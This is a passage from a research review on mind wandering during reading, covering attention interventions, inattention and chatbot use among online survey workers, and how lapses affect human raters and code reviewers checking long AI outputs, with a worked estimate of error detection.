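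Quizzes do not necessarily stop lapses from increasing. In Forrin and colleagues' study, students answered questions after each Wikipedia passage, yet their lapses more than tripled over eight passages. The increase might have been steeper without the questions, but the study had no group that read without them. The questions also had no stated consequences, whereas a teacher's quiz may affect a grade.

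### Questions timed to lapses

Quizzes interrupt attentive readers as well as inattentive ones. A program that could tell them apart could interrupt less often. D'Mello and colleagues described a first attempt in *Zone out no more*. Their program asked a multiple-choice question about the page when a reader's eye movements suggested a lapse. Readers who answered wrongly could reread the page and try again. To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers paired each reader with another who received the same questions on the same pages, regardless of the second reader's own eye movements.

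The two groups scored about the same on a test afterwards. Readers with the well-timed questions did better only on pages where the detector judged them attentive and their partners inattentive. The researchers took this as a sign that the questions had corrected gaps in understanding, but attentive readers should do better than inattentive ones even without questions. Some participants said they had skimmed the page for the answer.

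In *Eye-Mind reader*, Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020) redesigned the program to make skimming less useful. They chose 6,500 words of the old book about soap bubbles, partly because they expected it to bore people, and divided the text into 15 sections of three to five screens. At the end of each section, the program averaged the detector's estimates for that section's screens. The higher the average, the more likely the program was to stop readers and ask them to explain in writing an idea from the section, such as when water will run through a sieve.

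The program scored each explanation by how many words it shared with five model answers, counting synonyms. These scores agreed moderately well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.67). Readers with poor scores had to reread the section and write a new explanation. The program hid the answer box while they reread, because people in pilot tests had searched the text for answers when they could turn the pages while writing.

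The researchers analysed 35 pairs of students. Both members of a pair again got the same questions at the same points. Each student stopped about five times, then took one test of facts and inferences immediately and another a week later.

| Correct answers | Timed to lapses | Paired readers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, immediately | 69% | 70% |
| Inferences, immediately | 47% | 48% |
| Facts, a week later | 56% | 53% |
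| Inferences, a week later | 44% | 39% |

None of these differences was significant. Mills and colleagues then left out questions about sections that came before a pair's first interruption, since both readers had the same experience up to that point. This removed 19 per cent of the data. There was still no difference immediately after reading, but a week later readers with well-timed questions scored 58 per cent on facts and 45 per cent on inferences, while their partners scored 52 and 39 per cent. Both differences were significant, with effect sizes of 0.35 for facts and 0.31 for inferences.

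Leaving out those questions was reasonable, because the timing could not have affected them. But the benefit appears in only two of the eight comparisons, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, and a correction for multiple tests would probably remove it. The benefit is also small, since six percentage points amount to about one and a half extra facts and less than one extra inference per reader.

The scores for readers' first explanations were unrelated to the detector's estimates of their inattention, which casts doubt on the reason for the benefit. If the program had found lapses that damaged understanding, people should have written worse explanations when it rated them as more inattentive. Mills and colleagues suggest that the questions and rereading had already repaired the damage, but readers wrote their first explanations before they reread anything. Perhaps the scoring was too crude to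 reveal the relationship, or the detector was not accurate enough.

There is better evidence that the rereading helped at the time. Among people who had to try again, those with well-timed questions improved their explanations about twice as much as their partners. But the two groups' second explanations were about equally good, so those with well-timed questions improved more because their first explanations were worse.

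Being sent back to reread a section adds about two-thirds to its reading time, not counting any time spent writing. People apparently took about 1.7 minutes to read a section the first time and about 1.1 minutes to reread one. The published table labels these figures as seconds, but they are presumably minutes, because nobody could read a section of about 400 words in under two seconds.

The pairs also can't show whether the program is better than reading without interruption, because both members of each pair stopped to self-explain. Mills and colleagues deliberately left out an uninterrupted group, arguing that questions and self-explanation are known to help and would have made the comparison unfair. That is sensible for a study of timing, but a publisher or teacher deciding whether to interrupt readers needs that comparison too. IES's description of a 2011 grant to Schooler outlines a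 design that would provide it, in which some students receive prompts when they are likely to be mind wandering, some at random points and some not at all.

### Reading with a voice

The trial with the clearest gains in both focus and comprehension used text-to-speech, in which a computer reads a text aloud and highlights each word. In *Text-to-speech applications to reduce mind wandering in students with dyslexia*, Bonifacci, Colombini and colleagues tested 70 Italian-speaking children aged 8 to 13, 20 of whom had dyslexia. Each child read one short story silently and listened to another while following the words on the screen. Eight times during each story, the child rated their focus from 1 to 5.

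The children understood the stories better with the computer voice than when reading silently, and they rated themselves as more focused. The gain in focus was largest for those with dyslexia, who were less focused than the others when reading silently but about equally focused with the voice. The computer decoded the words for them, which may have freed attention that struggling readers need to keep other thoughts away.

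When the computer in this experiment read the story aloud, it also read the comprehension questions aloud, so some children may have scored better because they understood the questions, not because they had followed the story more closely. The stories were only about 290 words long, with a probe roughly every 36 words. People who have to rate their focus that often have little time for their minds to wander, and the study doesn't show whether hearing the text would still help after half an hour.

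Fluent adults have less to gain from listening while they read. Bonifacci and colleagues cite an experiment by Kopp and D'Mello in which the minds of adults who read along with a synchronised voice wandered about as much as those of adults who read silently. The minds of adults who only listened wandered more than those of either group. A person who listens to a report while washing up may therefore take in less than one who sits down and reads along with the same recording.

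Studies disagree on whether reading aloud reduces mind wandering. Varao-Sousa and others found that people's minds wandered least when they read aloud, more when they read silently and most when they listened. Franklin and colleagues found more mind wandering when people read aloud than when they read silently, and their students took longer when reading aloud and understood no more. Reading a long text aloud therefore takes extra time and may not reduce mind wandering.

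### Mindfulness training

Researchers have studied mindfulness training more than any other way of preventing mind wandering. People practise keeping their attention on a sensation, such as breathing, and bringing it back whenever they notice that it has strayed, much as a reader has to bring it back to the text. Mrazek and others (2013) reported that such training reduced mind wandering and improved working memory capacity and scores on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school.

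This does not show that greater capacity reduced the lapses, since fewer lapses during the span tests could themselves have raised the scores.

Later results have been less consistent. According to Mills and colleagues, the evidence that mindfulness training reduces mind wandering is weaker than the evidence for its other benefits, particularly for exercises shorter than 30 minutes. Seli and colleagues report criticisms that the comparison groups are often unsuitable and that people who have just completed a course may try harder on the tests because they sense that the researchers expect them to improve.

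The metronome experiment shows why the second criticism matters. The offer of an early finish took a minute to explain and reduced lapses by 18 points without training. A course that makes people more eager to do well could produce a similar reduction without improving their ability to control attention. A fair trial would give the comparison group a course that raises the same expectations, and test both groups again weeks later on texts they have no special reason to read well.

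### Shorter sections and breaks

Publishers could put less text on each screen without interrupting readers. Forrin and colleagues found that short sections led to fewer lapses in attention but no reliable gain in comprehension, and this reduction may fade for people who see only short sections. The drawbacks are small, but readers have to press a key more often and may find it harder to look back.

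Breaks are a more obvious remedy for attention that declines over time, but theories of mind wandering differ on what effect a break should have. If mental work drains a resource, rest should restore it. But if readers drift because they get too little out of the text, a break leaves the text just as dull, and their attention may recover only for a page or two.

Forrin and colleagues' students partly recovered between passages, but we can't attribute this to the pause alone, because the topic also changed. Where a break falls may matter as much as how long it lasts. Mills and colleagues cite research in which people remembered material better when it was divided by a shift from one event to another, apparently because they update their mental picture at such points and commit what came before to memory. A pause at the end of a chapter could help memory in the same way, but a pause in the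 middle of an argument could harm it, because the reader would have to rebuild a half-finished situation model on returning.

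## Inattention among online workers and remote participants

Most of the readers described so far sat in a laboratory with an experimenter nearby. Many people now read at home through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where researchers and companies pay workers for each short task they complete.

Suppose a worker earns a fixed fee for reading a ten-page report and answering questions about it. A worker who thinks about a phone call while reading every line is mind wandering. One who watches television while reading is multitasking, and one who scrolls to the end to collect the fee is rushing. One who deceives whoever is paying, for instance by using several accounts or by submitting a chatbot's answers when the rules forbid it, is committing fraud. Any of these workers may answer the questions wrongly, but only mind wandering is a lapse in the sense laboratory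 researchers use.

### Thought probes at home and in the laboratory

In *The Effects of Mind-Wandering, Cognitive Load, and Task Engagement on Working Memory*, Cotton, Sandry and Ricker (2024) gave psychology students the same memory task online or in person. The students saw four coloured squares, judged up to four digits as odd or even, and then said whether one of the squares had changed colour. After each of 144 trials they chose from eight descriptions of what they had just been thinking about.

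| Thinking about | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 58.6% | 44.7% |
| How the task was going | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Their surroundings | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Anything else | 13.8% | 27.5% |

Cotton and colleagues counted every answer except "the task" as mind wandering, which gives rates of 41 per cent in person and 55 per cent online. If thoughts about how the task was going are excluded, the rates are 15 and 35 per cent, a much larger relative difference. But the students chose whether to take part online, and the less motivated ones may have preferred to stay at home.

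The online and in-person students remembered the squares about equally well, but the online students left out 41 per cent of the odd-or-even judgements, compared with 9.5 per cent in person, and several never made one. Someone who skips every judgement for a whole session has probably decided not to bother rather than drifted off.

Diede, Gyurkovics and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of context on mind-wandering in younger and older adults*, found the opposite with a sustained attention task. According to Cotton and colleagues, both age groups reported less mind wandering at home than in the laboratory, perhaps because a laboratory offers so little else to attend to. *In the lab and in the wild* similarly argues that inattention in a bare room can hardly be anything but mind wandering, while elsewhere people, noises and devices compete for attention. This would explain why the online students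 thought more about their surroundings, but not why they also had more daydreams and worries.

Neither experiment involved reading a long text, and their results point in opposite directions, so there is no good basis for raising or lowering laboratory lapse rates to fit people who read at home.

### Using other media during a study

Drody, Pereira and Smilek (2023), in *A desire for distraction*, pooled 16 online studies from their University of Waterloo laboratory, with 2,972 participants. After each study, participants said whether they had been doing anything else at the same time. Some versions of the question gave examples, such as looking at another browser window, listening to music or using a phone. On average, 38 per cent said yes (95 per cent interval 25 to 50), and the figures for single studies ranged from 9 to 85 per cent.

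The 38 per cent figure is the share of people who did something else at any point, although Cotton and colleagues cite it as a share of time. Someone who checked one message counts the same as someone who watched a film throughout. In one study, students marked on a scale what percentage of the time they had spent on other visual media, and Drody and colleagues counted any answer above zero. If each of the 38 per cent had spent a quarter of the session on something else, multitasking would have taken up less than a tenth of the group's time. Drody and colleagues' comparison with laboratory mind wandering, which takes up 30 to 70 per cent of the time, is therefore misleading.

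Students multitasked more often than MTurk workers (44 versus 25 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance. The studies also included no reading tasks. Most participants watched videos or took attention tests, which continue while a person looks away. A reader who picks up a phone usually stops reading and can resume from the same line.

Multitasking may also replace some mind wandering. Drody and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could use other media reported less mind wandering, and this decrease was tied to an increase in multitasking. A low rate of mind wandering among people at home may therefore mean only that they were multitasking instead.

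### One task on two platforms

Albert and Smilek (2023), in *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, gave the same 25-minute task to about 80 people from each platform. Participants watched a series of grids, each with four shapes, and had to say where a given shape had been in the latest grid. When probed during the task, they reported whether their minds had been wandering, and at the end they answered a question about multitasking.

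In a second experiment, Albert and Smilek required MTurk workers to have completed over 1,000 tasks instead of 100, and raised their payment from $6.25 to $8.40, which matched the purchasing power of their Prolific payment. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the platforms.

| MTurk compared with Prolific | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.05 | 0.38 |
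| Odds of reporting mind wandering | 4.36 | No significant difference |
| Odds of multitasking with media | 19.8 | 5.3 |

If a typical Prolific participant's mind wandered at 10 per cent of probes, an odds ratio of 4.36 would mean a rate of about 33 per cent on MTurk. The platform mattered a great deal in the first experiment and less in the second. Because pay and the entry requirements changed together, the second experiment can't show which of them helped.

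In the first experiment, MTurk workers who reported more mind wandering were less accurate, but this relationship disappeared among the better-paid workers in the second. Albert and Smilek suggest that the better-paid workers were inclined to report less inattention than their performance implied.

These workers do not seem to have rushed. Those on MTurk took about 70 minutes from accepting the task to submitting it, compared with 44 on Prolific. The computer set the pace of the attention task, so the MTurk workers probably spent much of the extra time on other things.

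### What attention checks catch

Researchers who run online studies often insert attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them can answer. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* describes the main kinds. An instructed-response item tells people to select a given answer, such as "strongly disagree". A bogus item makes a claim that nobody could truthfully accept, such as "All my friends are mermaids". Researchers also use instructional manipulation checks, in which a line inside a paragraph of instructions tells people to ignore the next question and do something else. Another method is to set a minimum reading time for a page and discard anyone who spent less.

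In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, researchers gave people from four sources two bogus items and one instructional manipulation check. MTurk workers passed an average of 2.28 of the three checks, failing about 24 per cent, and Prolific workers passed 2.79, failing about 7 per cent. People on all the platforms did worse on the instructional manipulation check than on the bogus items. They may have been tired, since it came in the last part of the study, or it may have been harder to spot.

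MTurk workers did better in an earlier comparison, *Online panels in social science research*, where 90 per cent of those who had passed a screening test went on to pass all four attention checks. That result also shows that the checks are a poor measure of mind wandering. If the workers' minds had wandered 30 per cent of the time, a common rate for laboratory readers, and they had failed every check that came during a lapse, only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, would have passed all four. Having to answer a question probably brings people's attention back for long enough to answer it, though these workers may instead have been unusually attentive.

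Adding more attention checks makes a good reader more likely to fail one. A reader whose mind wanders only 10 per cent of the time, and who fails any check that comes during a lapse, has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten checks. A researcher who excluded everyone who failed a check would lose most of the good readers. But with only one or two checks in a 40-page report, a reader could miss whole sections and still pass.

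Minimum reading times catch people who rush, but they do little to detect lapses of attention. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, so a researcher might set the minimum at 50 seconds. A reader who daydreams through the entire page will probably still take about two minutes. In Steindorf and Rummel's eye-tracking experiment, readers whose minds were wandering took slightly longer over a sentence than attentive readers. Someone who leaves the page open while answering the door would also meet the minimum.

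### Pay, rejection and reputation

When online workers get a fixed fee for each task, they earn more per hour by working faster. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a survey meant to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who finished in half the time would have earned $30 an hour. Workers may also do many such tasks in a row. According to an account from Stanford GSB, 40 per cent of about 800 Prolific users in one study had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. If attention declines with time on task, some of them may have been tired before they started.

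The risk of rejection gives online workers a reason to stay attentive. *Can mind-wandering be timeless?* explains that MTurk workers are paid only if the person who posted the task approves their work. Researchers also often admit only workers with high approval rates. Under the 98 per cent requirement that Xu and Malkin used, a worker with 1,000 submissions must have had fewer than 20 rejected. Prolific allows researchers to refuse payment to people who fail attention checks, while MTurk's policies do not mention inattention. Albert and Smilek think this could explain part of the difference in inattention between the platforms, either because Prolific workers fear losing their pay or because inattentive people avoid Prolific.

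One test of the effect of risk was inconclusive. Some participants had an 80 per cent chance of losing their points after a mistake, and others a 20 per cent chance. The higher risk improved accuracy only among MTurk participants in the first experiment, and it never reduced reported mind wandering. However, participants risked losing only points, not money or reputation.

In 2016, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported that MTurk workers passed instructional manipulation checks more often than students did. This was true even when the checks were new, so the workers can't simply have memorised the answers. They may have learned from experience that instructions can contain traps, and so read them carefully. That habit would not necessarily keep their attention on the twelfth page of a report, where they expect no trap.

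### Answers written by language models

Researchers used to treat a thoughtful written answer as a sign that someone had read the question. A worker can now paste the question into a chatbot and submit a fluent reply without reading either. But using a chatbot does not prove inattention, since a worker may have read everything closely and then used it to check grammar.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin recorded what 250 people typed, copied and pasted during a survey about privacy and drones. They suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the basic version of the survey, 8 per cent of people on Prolific (only four people) and 84 per cent on MTurk met at least one of these criteria. About 41 per cent of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses,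 so some of them may have been working together or been the same person.

People suspected of using AI took a median of 606 seconds, compared with 372 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that a minimum reading time would catch them. Their answers to one open question were also longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12, so a test for careless or very short answers would have favoured them.

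Of the 46 participants suspected of using AI, 67 per cent answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the other 153. The leading chatbots all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, so the participants who got it wrong had probably chosen an answer themselves without reading carefully. But 41 of the suspected users came from MTurk, and 145 of the others came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore almost entirely between platforms, and the difference in comprehension may have little to do with AI.

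Counting how often people left the survey page also worked poorly. A rule based on frequent tab switching was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for flagging no one.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how common AI use is on Prolific, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions. The 5 per cent of workers who used it most accounted for 64 per cent of these cases.

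The figures are much higher when researchers count people instead of submissions. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34 per cent of participants on a popular platform said they had used language models to help answer open questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the workers whose histories they examined had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. These workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, so even those who almost never used it had many chances to be counted.

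The 1 per cent figure could be too low, because 76.5 per cent of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since all the workers were regular ChatGPT users. AI help was more likely in submissions that took longer, which matters for long texts. People may be more tempted to use AI during longer tasks, or may just have more time to ask it a question.

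Sehgal and colleagues also found that researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. They approved all 60 of the assisted submissions in which the instructions had visibly forbidden AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector does not screen. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing some that came from language models. Most of the 44 identified these answers by their writing style, and only five used automated detectors.

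AI agents that complete whole studies on their own seem to be rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that such agents make up no more than 1 per cent of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific study that reached a similar conclusion. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose work showed that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

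Trying to stop people from using AI does not make them read. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on MTurk and estimated that at least 27.5 per cent still used AI. They also found that 29 per cent of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, or "traffic jam" in reply to one about how drone operators should combine people's data.

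## Raters who read long AI outputs

Companies that build language models pay people to read what the models write and judge its quality. These raters may compare two answers, score one or mark its mistakes, and developers use their judgements to train models. Some outputs now run to thousands of words, and a rater whose mind wanders for two pages may miss an error on those pages.

Nobody appears to have measured how often raters' minds wander while they read long AI outputs. Researchers have recorded where raters look, how long they take and whether they pass attention checks, but they do not seem to have interrupted raters with thought probes. Most of the texts in these studies were short, at around 1,000 words or fewer. Any estimate therefore has to come from laboratory studies of other readers.

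### Where raters look

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as each rated pairs of answers to 30 prompts. The answers averaged 58 words, or about 15 seconds of reading. The researchers report an omission rate of 0.51, which is apparently the share of words a person never fixated on. This rate may overstate inattention, because skilled readers skip many short words and the eye tracker took only 60 readings a second. The conditions favoured attention, because everyone had at least a Master's degree and could decline prompts on subjects they did not know.

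de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, replaced the eye tracker with a mouse. Their program blurred the text and revealed only the words near the cursor. They had 300 people on Prolific judge ten pairs of chatbot answers each, so that three people judged every one of 1,000 pairs. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words together and never exceeded 825, because the researchers left out the longest tenth.

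The raters rested the cursor on 55 per cent of the words in the answers for long enough to count as reading them. De Langis and colleagues expected a figure well below 100 per cent, since people pass quickly over words like "the". But the raters skipped more towards the end of an answer, especially in answers they went on to reject, whereas ordinary skipping should be about as common at the end as at the start. The researchers conclude that people often make up their minds partway through.

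Stopping early is a decision rather than a lapse of attention, but the rater misses an error in the last paragraph either way. Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58 and 57 per cent), so agreement would not have revealed who stopped early. Reading half an answer may be enough to judge which of two is more helpful, but not to find an error in the other half.

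Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of MTurk workers who questioned chatbots and rated the replies. People reached the end of short replies quickly and went back over them. With long replies, they spent more of their time on the early part. Some barely read the replies.

In a study by Chang and colleagues, 39 of 83 workers fell below the thresholds for keeping their gaze on the text or for how much of it they viewed. The researchers checked the summaries these 39 had written and removed 24 of the workers, who had done 9.4 per cent of the tasks. Some low scores may reflect a poor webcam, but the published reading patterns probably leave out many of the least attentive workers. Even these workers had chosen their own topics and questions, which hired raters often can't do.

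### Time logs and attention checks

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories over a week, for $100. The stories were about 500 words long. At 238 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed for adults, a pair takes 4.2 minutes to read. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, which left a minute to answer six questions.

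The fastest student spent a median of 108 seconds on each pair, which would mean reading more than 550 words a minute even if answering the questions took no time. The researchers kept this student's ratings, partly because the student was an experienced reader who worked at a steady pace. Leaving the ratings out also changed the overall results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. But removing the ratings of someone who guessed could have changed the results just as little. The seven students preferred the "reasoning" models in 55 per cent of their votes, so removing a person who chose at random would move that average by about one point.

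Three of the seven students reported fatigue, and one of them said it would have changed their answers. The time logs showed no sign of fatigue, since the students' pace stayed stable over the 60 pairs. But a steady pace is weak evidence of attention, because laboratory readers spend about as long on a sentence when their minds are wandering as when they are paying attention.

For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on having crowdworkers judge summaries. They screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24 per cent passed. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for subjective judgements about longer texts. This is a single project, and the workers may have been rushing, so the result is weak evidence about mind wandering in particular.

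Some evidence also suggests that raters become mechanical over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two of the three people, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The researchers call this "autopilot" behaviour, although a batch with many similar texts would also produce longer runs.

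### More output for each reviewer

Programmers keep good records of what happens when AI output grows faster than the number of people who read it. They submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI.

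| Share of pull requests with | Before AI-written code spread | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of human-reviewed pull requests approved without comment rose from roughly 56 per cent to 69 per cent.

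A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, so these figures measure activity, not attention. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the reversal rate misses many defects. They also found that AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes and took 20 per cent longer from first review to acceptance. The reviewers who did engage with AI code do not seem to have been careless.

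Public projects show a milder version of this pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

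Reviewers also hand some of the reading to AI. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The researchers suspect that growing workloads push people towards these tools, and their results do not support the idea that the tools remove the difficulty. Someone who reads an AI summary of a change may pay close attention and still miss a faulty line that the summary leaves out.

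### What carries over from the laboratory

Readers in laboratory studies often fail to notice that their minds have wandered, and raters probably do too, since nothing about the job would make them better at observing their own thoughts. Raters should also miss more errors when their minds wander. In the closest laboratory equivalent, an experiment by Schad and colleagues, students looking for planted errors missed about two in five. But those students were reading children's stories in an easy chair, under conditions designed to make their minds wander.

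Laboratory lapse rates are much less likely to carry over to raters. They range from about one probe in eight to nearly half, depending on the text and the method, and no study has shown where raters fall in that range. The increase in lapses over time probably applies to a rater's first half-hour, but few studies have measured what happens later in a shift.

Someone who relies on a rater needs to know how likely the rater is to miss a particular error. The correlation between attention lapses and comprehension does not help much with this either, because it describes how readers differ from one another on a test.

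### A worked estimate

Suppose a rater reads a 10,000-word output once, at 238 words a minute, which takes about 42 minutes. Let p be the share of the reading that is off task, a the chance of catching an error while attentive, and b the chance of catching one during a lapse. Then:

expected detection rate = (1 − p) × a + p × b

Forrin and colleagues' students were off task at 37 per cent of probes when they read Wikipedia passages in longer sections, so 37 per cent is a reasonable starting point for p, the probability that a rater's mind is wandering. The values of a and b, the detection rates for attentive and wandering raters, are assumptions. If an attentive rater catches 70 per cent of errors and a wandering one catches 30 per cent, the expected rate is 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3, or about 55 per cent. This rater would miss the error in an output with one serious error about 45 per cent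 of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a rater whose mind never wandered.

| Caught when attentive | Caught during a lapse | 20% off task | 37% off task | 50% off task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 58% | 48% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 16% | 15% |

The last row represents an error that few people would recognise even with full attention, such as a wrong date in an obscure piece of history. Perfect attention would raise detection from 16 to only 20 per cent, so a rater with better knowledge or time to check sources would help far more. Lapses reduce detection most for errors that are easy to see only when the rater is following the meaning. Even if a wandering rater caught none of these, lapses would remove only 37 per cent of the errors that an attentive rater would have caught.

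The formula assumes a single reading. A rater who noticed half of the lapses and reread those parts attentively would be off task for only 18.5 per cent of the text and would catch about 63 per cent of errors. The rereading would add about eight minutes. The formula also assumes that errors are no more common where the rater drifts. If difficult passages contain more errors and also make minds wander, raters will catch a smaller share of errors than the table shows.

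### Errors near the end

Lapses become more common as people read on, so a late error is more likely to coincide with one. In the experiment with non-fiction texts at five levels of difficulty, the straight-line estimate of the lapse rate was 25 per cent at the start and 44 per cent after half an hour. Extending the line to 42 minutes gives 52 per cent. With the same a and b as before, the chance of catching an error falls from 60 per cent on the first page to 49 per cent on the last. The decline may be gentler, because the flatter curve fitted to the same readers gives a 62 per cent chance of catching an error at the start and 56 per cent after half an hour.

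Raters may also stop reading before the end, as many of de Langis and colleagues' raters did with much shorter texts. If one rater in four never read the last page, the chance of catching an error there would fall from 49 to about 37 per cent.

Raters may also miss contradictions, because noticing that page 30 contradicts page 4 requires taking in both pages. If a rater has a 0.63 chance of being attentive at each page, and the two are independent, the chance of being attentive at both is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 per cent. The later an error appears, the more earlier text it may contradict. Raters who read the conclusion first, or who search back through the text for related claims, would miss fewer contradictions.

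### What a second rater adds

If two raters each catch 55 per cent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both miss an error 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 per cent, of the time. Together they catch 80 per cent. But two people reading the same dull section may both drift there, and then their misses coincide:

chance that both miss = (average chance of a miss)² + covariance of their misses

The covariance measures how much the two raters tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, both raters are attentive for the same 63 per cent of the text and drift during the same 37 per cent. At least one of them catches 91 per cent of the errors in the first part and 51 per cent in the second, which averages 76 per cent. The second rater then adds 21 percentage points, instead of the 25 they would add if the raters' lapses were independent.

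The difference between drifting independently and drifting together is small in this example because a wandering rater still catches 30 per cent of errors. If a wandering rater caught nothing, one rater would find 44 per cent of errors, two who drift independently would find 69 per cent, and two who drift together would find 57 per cent. Two raters who both skip the last page are no more likely to catch an error there than one who skips it. They may even look more reliable, because both will report no errors there and so agree.

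### Why the true rate may differ

Raters have more reason to concentrate than most laboratory readers because they are looking for faults and have to give a verdict. Scoring, commenting and checking claims also interrupt the reading, which may bring attention back. Pay could reduce lapses if it depends on the quality of the work. In the metronome experiment, offering participants the chance to leave early for good performance cut lapses from 67 to 49 per cent. Experts should find the vocabulary easier and may care more about the subject, and both tend to reduce lapses. A lawyer checking an AI-written contract for a client may therefore be off task much less than 37 per cent of the time.

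Other conditions of the work increase mind wandering. Raters often cannot choose what they read, and after several hours they may be reading their tenth answer to a similar question. Raters paid a flat fee per output earn more by finishing sooner, though that may lead to skimming rather than mind wandering.

Fluent prose makes errors harder to catch, whether or not it affects how often people drift. The students in Schad and colleagues' study were best at noticing invented words, but language models seldom make errors that obvious. Their mistakes are usually grammatical and confidently worded, so a rater who is recognising words without following the argument is unlikely to notice them. Fluency would therefore lower b more than it raises p. If most outputs are fine, raters may also stop expecting errors, which would lower a.

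### Measurements that would settle it

Researchers could estimate all of these quantities in one experiment by planting errors in long AI outputs and probing raters shortly after they pass some of the errors. Each probe would show whether the rater had been on task, and the rater's marks would show whether they had caught the error. With 40 raters and ten probed errors each, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for a and 7 for b, if raters were off task at 37 per cent of the probes. The margins would be somewhat wider in practice, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

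The researchers would have to place each error early for some raters and late for others. Otherwise they could not tell whether raters missed late errors because they came late or because they were harder to spot. If several people read each output, the researchers could also see how often they miss the same errors.

Mouse tracking could identify skipped passages that probes might miss. Some raters should also work without probes. If they caught about as many errors as raters with probes, the probes probably did not change how people read. The experiment would have to last several hours, because most existing measurements of lapses come from the first half-hour of reading, and raters would have to do their usual work for their usual pay.
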